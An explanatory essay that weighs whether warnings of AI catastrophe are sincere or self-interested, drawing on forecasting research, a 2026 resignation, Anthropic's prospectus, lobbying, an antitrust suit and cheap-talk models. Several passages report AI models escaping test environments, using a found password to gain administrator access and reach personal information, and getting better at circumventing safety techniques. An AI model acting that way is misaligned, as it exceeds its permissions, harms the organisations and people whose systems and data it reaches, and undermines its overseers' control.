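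Some forecasters overreact to whatever they have just learned. NYU Stern's *The Fallacy of the Perfect Crystal Ball* explains that they make more extreme predictions and so have more chances of a famous success. The remedy is to look at everything a forecaster has predicted. Hinton worked on neural networks for decades while most of the field thought them a dead end, and he was right. That is a good reason to trust his understanding of the technology, but as evidence of forecasting skill it is a single bold success, and it has to be considered alongside his prediction about radiologists. Kokotajlo's 2021 forecast is better evidence because it contains many claims and a reader can count the misses.

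Sceptics can't claim much credit for one correct forecast either. In the same imaginary market, someone who predicts calm every year will be right 95% of the time without knowing anything about shares.

### What people click on and repeat

Listeners seem to take confidence as a sign of knowledge. In an experiment that the psychologists Paul Price and Eric Stone published in 2004, people compared two imaginary financial advisers and tended to prefer the one who gave more extreme probabilities, even though that adviser was overconfident. This preference is understandable, since people who know a subject are often more confident about it, but it is easy to exploit because people can also sound sure about things they don't know.

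Bad news also attracts readers, but the effect is small. *Negativity drives online news consumption* (Robertson, Pröllochs and colleagues, 2023) analysed experiments that Upworthy, a website famous for its clickable headlines, ran between 2013 and 2015. Upworthy showed different visitors different headlines for the same story and counted the clicks. Across 12,448 of these experiments, each extra negative word in a headline of average length raised the click rate by 2.3%, and each positive word lowered it by 1%. The average click rate was 1.39%, so one negative word would raise it to about 1.42%.

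Because the story stayed the same, the experiments isolate the effect of wording. They can't show whether an article about AI killing everyone would attract more readers than one about AI curing cancer. Words related to sadness raised the click rate, but surprisingly, words related to fear lowered it slightly, and words related to anger had no clear effect. Lewis's claim in CSIS's essay that scary stories command larger audiences than happy ones would therefore fit the evidence on clicks better if "gloomy" replaced "scary".

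Fear may influence what people share more than what they click on. Robertson and colleagues note that clicking is private while sharing is public, and that earlier research had linked fear and anger to sharing. *Negative online news articles are shared more to social media* reports that people share negative articles more than other articles.

Once enough people repeat a claim, the repetition can keep it spreading. In 1999 the economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein called this an "availability cascade". People judge how likely something is partly by how easily it comes to mind, so a warning they hear often seems more plausible, and more of them repeat it. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, stresses that a warning spread this way need not be false.

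A related idea, the information cascade, shows how reasonable people can end up in the same position. Suppose some danger is equally likely to be real or imaginary, and each person has a private clue that is right two times out of three. People announce their opinions in turn. If the first two both say the danger is real, a third person whose clue suggests otherwise should still agree with them, because two clues outweigh one. So should everyone after that. When the first two people agree, they are wrong one time in five. The chance of error is still one in five after a million others have agreed, because nobody after the second person has added evidence. A belief that there is no danger can spread in the same way.

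### A resignation seen more than 100 million times

On September 8, 2026, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced on X that he was leaving Anthropic and the AI industry. He had trained models for three years, the last four months at Anthropic and the rest at OpenAI. He wrote that the two companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives", and that the people building AI earnestly believed it "could kill us all by the end of the decade".

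Coxon was better placed to make some of the claims in those sentences than others. He could report what his colleagues believed. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Coxon thought OpenAI's staff had not really absorbed what was at stake, while Anthropic's understood the danger but felt they had to get there before someone less responsible did.

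He said less about the companies' conduct. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* points out that he called their safety work inadequate to the pressure they were under, but not fake. In an interview for Axios' *Scoop* (2026), he said that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but feared that racing would eventually force companies to cut corners. His three years of training models gave him no special knowledge of whether AI will kill everyone.

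Several colleagues backed him up. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on aligning AI with human intentions, wrote that Coxon was right about what people there believed. He put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10% and said that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Samuel Marks, another team leader, wrote that more senior employees were more concerned. These statements are good evidence of opinion inside Anthropic but much weaker evidence of the danger, because people who work together and read the same arguments don't form their views independently. Hubinger's figure was also less unusual than the reaction implied, since over a third of the AI researchers surveyed in 2023 gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction, though not within ten years.

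In the same post, Coxon wrote that executives and senior researchers tone down their language in the press to sound sensible, but that he had heard the same people express fear. If he is right, concern for their reputations was pulling their public forecasts towards the consensus, as Ottaviani and Sørensen's theory would suggest. His own post drew the kind of attention that a forecasting contest rewards, but that doesn't mean he wrote it to get attention. He left two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested, although he still held equity in OpenAI.

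Coxon's post had over 150 million views by September 10. Lichtenberg compares it with very similar earlier warnings. Jan Leike, who had jointly led OpenAI's research on controlling superhuman AI, wrote when he resigned in May 2024 that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", and his post drew 6.1 million views. Mrinank Sharma, who left Anthropic's safeguards team in February 2026 warning that "the world is in peril", drew about 1 million in two days. Leike should have drawn at least as many views as Coxon if the strength of the argument or the seniority of the speaker determined how many people see a warning.

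Timing probably explains much of the difference. That summer OpenAI and Anthropic had each disclosed that models had broken out of test environments and into real companies' computers. Americans had also turned against data centres, and in two polls at least 71% opposed having one in their area. Forlini (2026), in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, thinks Coxon's confident tone and Hubinger's quick agreement helped too. One case can't separate these causes from luck, such as which large accounts happened to share the post early.

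Some of those 150 million views may therefore reflect a sensible reaction to new evidence, since the break-ins did happen. But the break-ins were public before Coxon's post, so a reader who had already taken them into account has no reason to raise their estimate of the danger again because the post was popular. The number of views also overstates the number of people. Huamani (2026), in *'Gambling with our lives'*, reports that the posts reached more than 100 million people, but X counts views, so the total can include the same person several times, as well as people who did not take the posts seriously.

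The claim also became stronger as it spread, as the 47% figure and Amodei's warning had. Coxon had written about what AI's builders believed could happen by the end of the decade, but the headline on Forlini's article attributed to Coxon himself the claim that AI could kill us all by 2030. Forlini mainly complained that Coxon gave no documents or examples that a regulator could act on. The journalist Ian Krietzberg similarly said that Coxon had revealed no non-public information about either company.

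Politicians reacted within two days anyway. The Republican senator Ted Cruz called the risk "scary as hell". Bernie Sanders, an independent on the left, said he would soon introduce a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence. In Britain a former Treasury minister called for an international treaty. Politicians have good reason to respond when voters are worried. The size of the audience is fair evidence that many voters were at least paying attention, but it isn't evidence of how likely the disaster was.

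Gary Marcus published a rebuttal on September 10, *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (Marcus, 2026), addressed to the CNN presenter who had interviewed Coxon. Marcus defended Coxon against false stories about his career and accepted his account of what people at the AI companies think, but saw less reason to believe that those people understood how the world works outside their technical field. He argued that even if a superintelligent machine wanted to take over, someone would still have to explain how it could kill every human, and nobody he had read had done so convincingly. He added that a decade of talk about doom had mainly made the AI companies richer, because investors hear that the technology is immensely powerful.

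Marcus's objection about the missing steps is a strong argument against a high probability of extinction by 2030. But his title is as unqualified as anything Coxon wrote, and he gave no probability either. If the risk Hubinger described were exactly 10% and spread evenly over ten years, the chance of extinction by the end of 2030 would be about 4%. Marcus and Hubinger may therefore disagree less about extinction by that date than their posts suggest.

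### A warning about jobs that was not quite a forecast

Warnings about jobs can spread in the same way. In February 2026 Citrini Research, a small firm that writes for investors, published a fictional memo dated June 2028. In it, AI has pushed American unemployment to 10.2%, people who have lost good salaries have stopped spending, and share prices have fallen 38%. The memo spread widely online. On the next trading day, shares in several companies it described as victims, including DoorDash and American Express, fell sharply, though new tariffs were also worrying investors.

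The fall in share prices shows that some investors took the memo seriously, or expected others to. It is poor evidence that AI will cause mass unemployment, because investors can copy one another as easily as users of X can. The memo's account of 2028 was a hypothetical chain of events that its writers found plausible.

Citrini said plainly that it was describing a scenario, not making a prediction, and it didn't say how likely the scenario was. That was honest, but it also protected the firm from blame for being wrong, while leaving it able, like the pundits in the contest, to be rewarded for being right. If unemployment does reach 10% in 2028, people will remember that Citrini saw it coming, and if it stays at 4%, the firm can reply that it never made a forecast.

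## Who gains from predicting disaster, and who gains from denying it?

Almost everyone in the AI debate has something to gain from the position they take. Anthropic presents itself as the careful AI company, Nvidia sells chips that fewer people would buy in a slowdown, and authors on both sides sell books. A critic can find a motive behind almost any prediction. A more useful test is to work out how someone with that motive would behave and check whether whoever made the prediction has behaved that way.

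Critics of alarming predictions make at least four accusations:

- warnings advertise how powerful a company's product is
- warnings frighten governments into making rules that burden the company's rivals
- talk of extinction distracts people from harm that AI is already doing
- alarm brings funding, readers and status to the people who spread it

A company might predict disaster to attract investors or to get strict rules passed. These motives can conflict, though people often treat them as one. A company that wants strict rules has to convince governments that its product is dangerous, and strict rules put investors off.

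The computer scientist Andrew Ng, who co-founded the research team Google Brain, listed incentives like these in *The Psychology of AI Doom*, a 2024 Halloween letter in The Batch. He added that a company can pose as the safe alternative to reckless competitors, and that people who sell help with safety rules gain when lawmakers pass more of them. He also thinks people become alarmist gradually, as praise for a mild warning encourages a stronger one and they then feel obliged to stay consistent. But Ng cautioned that any one person's motives are hard to guess. He has his own interests too, since he runs a fund that starts AI companies, and strict rules could be expensive for them.

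### Danger as an advertisement

Ng summed up the advertising theory by saying that a technology able to destroy the world "has to be worth a lot". Nirit Weiss-Blatt had made the same accusation against OpenAI in 2023, in Techdirt's *The AI Doomers’ Playbook*, and compared the case with an earlier scare about Facebook. People who feared that Facebook could persuade anyone of anything were unintentionally telling advertisers that its advertisements worked.

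In 2021 Lee Vinsel, who studies technology and society at Virginia Tech, coined the term "criti-hype" for criticism that accepts a company's grand claims about its product but presents them as bad news. According to Horning's *The postman always rings twice*, Vinsel often traced criti-hype to the money available for research on the ethics of speculative risks. Company executives were not his main target. Even a sincerely frightened critic can advertise a product by accident.

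Marcus, in *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*, makes this accusation against people who wanted to slow AI down, and adds that they helped convince the US government that language models were vital to the nation. But *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) offers a simpler explanation, which is that fear and investment rose together because ChatGPT impressed people.

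The advertising theory explains predictions about job losses better than predictions about extinction. Claiming that software can replace staff can help sell it to employers, and INET's *Russell’s Teapot*, an essay from an economics institute, accuses AI executives of making such predictions to impress investors and frighten workers. Warning employers that the software may kill their customers would be a much stranger way to sell it. A company that wants to seem powerful can promise great benefits instead, as Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind did when he forecast that AI could eliminate all disease in a decade or so.

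Technology shares fell after a frightening warning about AI in September 2026, though investors should pay more for AI companies after such a warning if danger sells. On Saturday, September 12, Dario Amodei wrote that AI might be able to take over the entire internet within six to 12 months, and called on the industry to slow down. On Monday the Nasdaq, an index dominated by technology companies, fell 1%, according to CBS News' *Tech stocks slump after AI execs call for industry slowdown* (2026). SoftBank, one of OpenAI's largest investors, fell 10% in Tokyo, according to 凤凰网's *美科技领袖呼吁放缓AI开发，全球AI股普跌* (2026), a Chinese report relaying CNBC.

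Roytburg (2026) reported in *Wall Street's AI doomsday trade is here* that Nvidia's shares fell more than 3% while those of Meta, Microsoft and Alphabet rose. These three companies spend enormous sums on AI equipment, and investors seem to have thought that a slowdown would let them spend less. The shares moved as one would expect if investors were thinking about spending rather than being impressed by the power of AI.

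The market's reaction counts against the simplest version of the advertising theory, but it isn't a clean test. Amodei's essay included both a warning and a proposal for a slowdown, so the proposal could have pushed shares down even if the warning impressed people. Anthropic and OpenAI also had no public share price.

A longer study is also inconclusive. Shen (2026), in *Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?*, sorted 7,787 Wall Street Journal articles from 2016 to 2025 by the type of AI risk they covered. Shen then tested whether shares that respond more strongly to each type of news earn higher returns on average, as compensation for the risk. Only the category labelled misinformation had a reliable effect, of about half a percent a month, and peaks in that category's coverage mostly reflected news about AI laws. The articles yielded no usable measure for the category that covers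 failures of AI safety, so the study doesn't establish how warnings of extinction affect share prices.

### What Anthropic told its investors

In its prospectus of October 26, 2026, the document a company must publish before selling shares to the public, Anthropic warned potential investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and acknowledged that people inside the company shared this concern (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). The risk section took up 93 of 335 pages, compared with 38 of more than 250 for SpaceX (Ortutay, 2026, *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*).

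The length of the risk section proves little. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, counts 69,800 words for Anthropic and 15,600 for Meta, but 50,400 for Quantinuum, which makes quantum computers. Lawyers encourage long lists because shareholders who lose money may sue over a risk the company left out, but have little reason to sue over a listed risk that never happened. The extinction warning is especially unlikely to deter investors. They have no financial reason to avoid a company because it might kill everyone, since no other investment would pay out afterwards either.

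Other admissions could cost Anthropic money. Four of its models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' computer systems during security tests, and in one case the model used a password it had found to gain administrator access and reach someone's personal information. Anthropic said its models were getting better at circumventing some safety techniques, and that their abilities might advance faster than its protective measures. It also said that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophe. A company inventing dangers for publicity would have had good reason to leave these admissions out, though it might have been legally required to include them.

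The same document contains a sales pitch based on danger. Ortutay notes that Anthropic presents the share offering as a step towards reducing the risks of AI, and that the founders told investors they had started the company largely to help the world avoid those dangers. This is what Ng meant by playing the saviour. But someone who sincerely believes that AI is dangerous, and that their own company is safer than the others, would write the same letter.

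### Rules that burden rivals

In 1983 the economist Bruce Yandle observed that sincere and selfish people can end up supporting the same law. Baptists backed bans on Sunday alcohol sales because they disapproved of drinking, while bootleggers backed them because the bans removed legal competitors. Critics say that AI companies likewise support AI safety rules out of self-interest, or at least profit from the efforts of people who sincerely fear AI.

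The theory rests on sound arithmetic. If obeying a rule costs $10 million a year, that is 0.1% of revenue for a company that takes in $10 billion but 20% for one that takes in $50 million. Ng is particularly worried about developers of open models, which anyone can download and alter, because a rule that makes developers responsible for later misuse could stop them from releasing anything. Matthew Petti argued in Reason in September 2026 (*The 'AI safety' movement is making AI less safe*) that fear of superintelligence was making AI less transparent and more concentrated, which could be true even if the fear is sincere.

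Most of the big AI companies have not supported strict rules when they came up for a vote, which counts against the theory that they are deliberately using fear to burden rivals. California's safety bill SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train, so it would have spared most small companies. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it, and Anthropic gave it only cautious support after winning changes. Sam Altman asked the Senate for a licensing agency in 2023, but in 2025 told senators that requiring government approval before releasing a model would be "disastrous".

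Anthropic fits the accusation better. It supported California's later, milder safety law, and in February 2026 it gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that backs candidates who favour AI rules. But fear of AI has also hurt Anthropic, since the US government's June 2026 order restricted two of its models. The capture theory also can't easily explain why Anthropic would support rules that apply to the largest developers and exempt the start-ups it supposedly wants to crush. A defender of the theory might answer that weak rules now could prevent stricter ones later.

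### The lawsuit over slowing down

In a lawsuit filed on September 18, 2026, four people who pay for chatbots allege that the companies illegally agreed to slow down, which would make the plaintiffs' subscriptions worth less (AP, *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws*, 2026). This is a simpler accusation than capturing the government. Altman, Musk and Hassabis had all publicly agreed with Amodei's essay on the day it appeared. The plaintiffs object to rivals slowing down together, but not to a company slowing down on its own (Huamani, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, 2026).

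Such an agreement might be profitable. Suppose two companies each take in $10 billion a year and spend $6 billion on training new models, and customers go to whichever company has the better model. If only one company cuts its spending, it loses its customers. If both cut it to $4 billion, neither falls behind and each keeps an extra $2 billion. A company that sincerely fears its own models would want the same agreement, because if it slowed down alone, a rival that may be less careful would take the lead.

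To win, the plaintiffs must show that the companies made an agreement, since American law generally allows rivals to reach the same decision separately. Amodei had publicly asked the government for a narrow waiver so that companies could discuss safety. People planning a secret cartel don't usually ask the government for permission, but the request also shows that he knew such talks might be illegal. Altman replied that the work could go ahead without a waiver.

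The lawsuit's claims are so far unproven, and even a win for the plaintiffs wouldn't show that the companies had invented the danger. Nick Rowley, the plaintiffs' lead lawyer, seems to accept the warning about AI but object to the companies' remedy. He said that AI "could kill us all" if private companies control its safety through agreements among themselves.

### Does extinction crowd out present harms?

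In September 2026 several writers accused the executives of changing the subject. Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, found it suspicious that they spoke of extinction just as opposition to data centres and AI in classrooms was growing. She thought their sincerity mattered little because the talk was convenient either way. Ball (2026), in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, accepted that Coxon and Hubinger were sincere but worried that such claims would draw attention away from fraud, deepfakes and the theft of artists' work.

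In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested whether warnings of catastrophe distract individual readers from present harms. They ran three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read five news items about AI as a threat to humanity, others read about immediate harms or about benefits, and a control group read nothing. All participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely the outcomes were and how much they would matter.

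In the first and third experiments, the extinction stories raised people's ratings of AI's ability to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not consistently lower concern about immediate harms. In the first experiment, that concern rose slightly. In the second, people who had read about extinction thought immediate harms would matter less, by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale, but the result narrowly missed statistical significance after a correction for the number of tests. There was no such drop in the third and largest experiment, where every group thought AI more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones.

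This is good evidence that reading about extinction doesn't make people stop caring about deepfakes. But people can rate both dangers highly without having to choose between them, whereas editors have limited space on the front page and legislatures have limited time. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly notes that the experiments leave open what happens to funding, expertise and the attention of regulators.

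Talk of extinction may also be a poor way to distract the public. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and concluded that people respond more to lost jobs, damaged relationships and mental health problems than to the end of humanity. The researchers work for groups that want the public to act on AI, so they had no reason to play down a message that worked. However, the study came out ten months before Coxon's post drew 150 million views.

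Ball also argues that talk of rebellious machines can shift blame away from companies. When an OpenAI model broke into another company's systems during a test, many reports said that it had "gone rogue". But OpenAI had turned off the usual safeguards and accidentally left the model a route to the internet, so one could equally say that OpenAI had been careless. If companies use such talk to escape blame, we would expect them to describe their own accidents that way. But Anthropic said in its prospectus that it had found no evidence that its models pursued goals beyond their assigned tasks, although this is also the more reassuring thing to tell investors.

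### Funding, readers and status

Weiss-Blatt thinks the worst offenders are people whose business is spreading panic. She points out that the Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 letter calling for a pause in AI training, got 3.5 million of its 4 million euros for 2021 from Elon Musk's foundation. Musk signed the letter the same month he founded his own AI company, xAI, which could have used a pause to catch up. But he had already compared AI to "summoning the demon" in 2014, so he didn't invent the fear to suit the company.

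Money is a poor explanation for someone's warnings of disaster if they lose more than they gain by speaking out. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign a promise not to criticise it, although he thought this might cost him about $2 million in shares. For a skilled engineer, the best-paid option is usually to stay at an AI company and say little. Writers and campaigners who can't build AI have fewer well-paid alternatives, so money is a more plausible motive for them. Status is harder to rule out, since even someone who has given up a fortune may enjoy being admired.

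### Alexander's reply

In October 2026 Alexander declared all the stories about corporate plots "clearly false" and gave three reasons.

He points out that experts outside the big companies are just as concerned. The survey of 1,580 researchers, mostly academics, supports him, as do Bengio and Hinton, who left Google to speak freely. Company money therefore can't be the main source of the belief. But the survey doesn't show that any particular executive is sincere, and academics may also have their own reasons for alarm, such as the grants Vinsel complained about.

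His best evidence is that the company leaders were worried before they had companies. A 62-page record from October 2013 shows Amodei debating the danger of superintelligence with Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early campaigner on the subject. Amodei had no job in technology then, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic existed. In 2017, as an employee of OpenAI, he said in an interview that he hoped competing AI organisations could be made to cooperate on safety, much as he proposed in September 2026.

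This makes it very unlikely that Amodei invented the danger to sell Anthropic's products, but he might talk about it less often or less loudly if doing so hurt the business. Some sceptics pass the same test. Marcus traces his doubts about neural networks to work he published in 1998, long before he started selling a newsletter.

Alexander's reply also doesn't resolve the problem that early believers are more likely to choose to work in the industry. Suppose 1,000 of 10,000 computer scientists think that AI will soon be immensely powerful and dangerous. If 20% of the believers and 4% of the others join leading AI companies, the companies will employ 200 believers and 360 others. Believers will then make up about 36% of the staff, compared with 10% of the profession, although nobody has lied or changed their mind. An outsider who judges expert opinion by the companies' staff will overestimate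 how many informed people agree.

Alexander's remaining argument is that the plots would be "incredibly dumb". Warning that your product may kill people does invite regulation, lawsuits and resignations. But companies sometimes do foolish things, and a warning that hurts the industry can still help the firm that seems to act most responsibly.

All three arguments are about whether the warnings are honest, but they don't show that honest people will act differently from cynical ones. In *Against SURA*, Alexander (2026) considers what to do if governments can't agree on a global pause. He wants companies that take the danger seriously to be as far ahead as possible, so that they can use their lead for safety research before less careful rivals catch up. Vitalik Buterin (2026), co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, replied in *Contra Scott on SURA* that this leads to the same behaviour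 as the more openly aggressive plan of beating the bad guys to powerful AI. He thinks both plans amount to speeding up because "we are the good guys".

If Buterin is right, we can't tell from how quickly a company builds AI whether its leaders are afraid of it. *Is AI safety a smokescreen?* (Legum, 2026) calls the remedies in Amodei's September essay "relatively toothless", but an executive who feared AI might have proposed the same remedies if they expected rivals to ignore stricter ones.

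### The interests in playing risk down

Nvidia has the most obvious interest in denying disaster, because it sells chips to nearly everyone in the AI race. Slashdot's *Anthropic Commits to Independent AI Evaluators, Wants Slower Development* (2026) reports that the day after Nvidia's shares fell, its chief executive, Jensen Huang, argued against slowing down and advised developers to "run as fast as you can". In January 2026 he had complained that talk of the world ending was scaring people away from investing in AI. Huang may well believe this, but nobody can apply Alexander's test by checking what he thought before he had a stake, because he has run Nvidia since 1993.

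The campaign fund Leading the Future started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in pledges, including from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Its first target was Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had sponsored an AI safety bill. Brockman was therefore helping to fund a campaign against a supporter of regulation while OpenAI's chief executive warned about the dangers of AI. This is hard to reconcile with the theory that OpenAI spreads fear to get regulation. Its leaders may disagree with each other, or the company may like to talk about danger but not want the government to act on it.

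Some people who accuse others of profiting from fear have investments that fear could harm. In October 2025 David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". The New York Times reported the next month that he still had stakes in more than 400 companies with ties to AI. Sacks denied any conflict of interest. His investments give him as much reason to dismiss the danger as Anthropic has to stress it, though they don't make his accusation false.

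Politicians can gain from either position. AP reported that President Trump has called efforts to limit AI part of a "conspiracy". He wants growth and a lead over China, which gives him reasons to say so. Bernie Sanders, who wants to halt AI development, gains from alarm among voters who already distrust technology billionaires.

Rival laboratories have mixed interests. Yann LeCun, who says he isn't worried, runs an AI company worth about $3 billion that is trying to build an alternative to language models. He benefits if people think language models are a dead end, but rules that restrict all AI research would hurt him. Like Marcus, he held these views before he had the company. Even the companies that warn of danger have reasons to play it down. They need cautious customers to trust their products, and some softened their claims about jobs in the months before a planned share sale.

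People can also build careers on scepticism. Weiss-Blatt, who accuses others of making a business out of panic, writes a newsletter called AI Panic. Emily Bender and Alex Hanna published *The AI Con* in 2025, the same year that Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Ng's account of how people become more extreme applies to sceptics as well. A writer whose readers subscribe to hear that AI is overrated risks losing them by saying that it has improved.

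If that pressure is strong, we should expect sceptics to be slow to change their minds when AI does something they had ruled out. In the essay on doomers' own goals, Marcus reprinted a 2025 passage saying that the debate about the danger of AGI would become relevant only if AI could outcompete human scientists, and that he saw no evidence of this outside menial work. AI has since proved the Riemann hypothesis, so by that standard the debate is now relevant, at least in mathematics. INET's essay claims more flatly that the method behind language models has "reached a dead end", which did not describe 2026 well. These errors would be just as bad if the people who made them had no financial interest in the debate.

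The table compares the accusations with the evidence so far. Several accusations could be partly true at once, and each could apply to some speakers but not others.

| Hypothesis | What it predicts | Evidence by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Danger advertises power | AI shares rise after warnings; companies stress danger to investors | Many AI shares fell after Amodei's essay, but it also proposed a slowdown. Anthropic's prospectus lists costly admissions and also pitches the company as a remedy. |
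| Fear brings rules that burden rivals | Big companies support strict rules, especially ones that hurt small competitors | OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed SB 1047, which spared most small companies. Anthropic has supported some rules, but they apply mainly to large developers. |
| Warnings cover an agreement not to compete | Companies slow down together and save money | Four leaders publicly agreed on the aim. Shares in some big spenders rose. No court has found an illegal agreement. |
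| Extinction talk distracts from present harms | Concern about present harms falls when people read about extinction | Three experiments found no consistent fall. The effect on newspapers, funders and legislators is unknown. |
| Alarm brings funding, readers and status | People stop warning when it costs them more than it brings | Kokotajlo and others risked or gave up large sums. Campaigners and authors do earn a living from alarm. |
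| The warnings are sincere | People gave them before they could profit, and people with no stake agree | Amodei was worried in 2013, and many academics are worried too. Sincere people may still profit, and believers are more likely to join the industry. |
| Denial protects sales and investments | People who would lose from a slowdown dismiss the danger and oppose rules | Huang argued against slowing down, and investors funded a campaign against supporters of regulation. Their private beliefs are unknown. |
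| Scepticism brings readers and status | Sceptics are slow to revise their views when AI improves | Some claims about the limits of AI have aged badly. Marcus and LeCun held their views before they could profit from them. |

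## Does a speaker's motive count against the claim?

A bad motive is a reason to distrust someone's word, but not to reject their argument. Suppose leaked emails showed that an AI executive had warned of extinction only to raise the company's share price. People should then stop taking the executive's word, but the emails would not change how dangerous AI is.

### Arguments and testimony

People commit the genetic fallacy when they judge whether a claim is true solely by where it came from. LibreTexts' *Genetic Fallacy*, a textbook page, describes a president who dismisses a senator's argument as "politically motivated". The senator may well have wanted votes, but the president has not answered the argument.

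*Forms of the Genetic Fallacy* distinguishes why someone believes a claim from why it is true. A researcher might believe that AI is dangerous because all their friends do. If the researcher then argues that nobody yet knows how to check a model's goals, a listener can assess that argument without knowing anything about the friends.

The same essay says that a claim's origin has no bearing on its truth. That is too strong when the only evidence for a claim is that someone made it. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, imagines a man resting in a parked car with his eyes closed while someone nearby calls out the make and colour of each passing car. The man has some reason to believe the descriptions until he opens his eyes and sees that the speaker is wearing a blindfold. The blindfold removes his only reason for believing the descriptions, though they could still be true.

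Public statements about AI usually mix argument with testimony. Marcus's objection that nobody has explained how a machine could kill every human is an argument, and its strength doesn't depend on whether he sells a newsletter. Hubinger's figure of more than 10% is mostly testimony, because a listener who can't reconstruct the reasoning has to trust his judgement. A technical argument can also become testimony when the audience can't check its premises.

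### What an interested speaker's word is worth

A listener can judge how far to trust a claim by asking how likely the speaker would be to make it if it were false. Suppose the listener initially thinks there is a 5% chance that some danger is serious, which is odds of 1 to 19. After hearing a warning, the listener multiplies those odds by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability that the speaker would give the warning if the danger were serious, divided by the probability that they would give it if it were not.

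| Speaker | Chance of a warning if the danger is serious | Chance of a warning if it is not | Likelihood ratio | Listener's new belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warns whatever the facts | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1 | 5% |
| Likes to warn, but pays some attention to the facts | 0.9 | 0.3 | 3 | 14% |
| Has to give up money to warn | 0.5 | 0.05 | 10 | 34% |

Someone who would lose money by warning of a danger often stays silent even when the danger is real, but their warnings are the most credible because they would rarely give a false one.

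Critics go too far when they treat a speaker's motive as proof that there is no danger. No warning in the table lowers the listener's estimate below 5%. A warning would do that only if the speaker warned more often about imaginary dangers than about real ones, as a company would if it hid its true problems and advertised fictional ones. Without evidence of such behavior, a statement from someone with a stake in the matter is weak evidence that the claim is true and no evidence that it is false. A listener who moved from 5% to 14% on hearing a warning, and then learns that the speaker would have given it whether or not the danger was real, should go back to 5%.

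The same calculation applies to reassurance. If a chip seller would call AI safe whatever the facts, the seller's assurance should not change the listener's belief in either direction. Silence can be more informative. If the speaker with a ratio of 3 examines a new model and gives no warning, the listener's belief should fall from 5% to below 1%, because someone so ready to warn would probably have warned of a real danger.

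Goldman cites a 1999 review of research on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of studies funded by nonprofits reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those funded by drug companies. If both groups of studies covered the same mix of drugs, half of the drugs deserved criticism, and only those drugs received it, then the nonprofit-funded studies identified 76% of the bad drugs and the company-funded studies 10%. A reader who began with a 50% estimate that a drug was good could then raise it to 81% after a nonprofit-funded study with no criticism, and to 53% after a company-funded one. But the companies may have chosen better drugs to study, so the gap doesn't prove that their studies were biased.

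A biased source can also provide evidence of change. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), from Kokotajlo's group, uses surveys in which Anthropic's employees estimated how much AI sped up their programming. Their estimate rose from 1.25 times to 4 times in seven months, so the gain over working without AI grew twelvefold, from 0.25 to 3. The forecasters think the employees probably exaggerate. But if the employees had always claimed double the true gain, the true gain would have risen from 0.125 to 1.5, also twelvefold. The exaggeration would inflate the trend only if it were growing, which is possible if employees were becoming more excited about their company's product.

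### Cheap talk

Economists call a statement cheap talk when nobody can verify it and lying carries no penalty. In *Strategic Information Transmission*, Crawford and Sobel (1982) modelled a speaker who knows more than the listener and wants a slightly different decision from the one the listener would choose. They found that the speaker can credibly say only which of several broad ranges the truth lies in.

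For example, suppose an engineer knows how dangerous a new model is on a scale from 0 to 10. A regulator, who thinks every level equally likely, must decide how strict to be on the same scale. The regulator wants strictness to match the danger, but the engineer always wants it one point higher. If the regulator believed the engineer's figures, the engineer would say 5 when the danger was 4. The regulator would start subtracting a point, the engineer would add another, and soon the regulator could learn nothing from the figures.

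Two vaguer messages are still credible, "low" for a danger between 0 and 3 and "high" for anything above 3. The regulator sets the strictness at the middle of the reported range, which is 1.5 or 6.5. An engineer who knows that the danger is 2 wants a strictness of 3, and does better by truthfully saying "low" because 1.5 is closer to 3 than 6.5 is. Three messages could be credible if the engineer wanted only half a point more than the regulator, but none could be if the engineer wanted 2.5 points more.

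Cheap talk conveys more when speaker and listener want similar things. According to MIT OpenCourseWare's *Cheap Talk* (2024), it can reveal everything when their interests coincide and nothing useful when they are directly opposed. If the public thinks AI companies' interests are very different from its own, it should expect to learn little from their unsupported statements, whether alarming or reassuring.

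Speakers often face some penalty for lying. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* describes a continuum from cheap talk, where lying itself carries no penalty, to cases where people can withhold information but cannot lie. A television interview about p(doom) is close to the cheap-talk end. A share prospectus is further along, because investors can sue over false statements.

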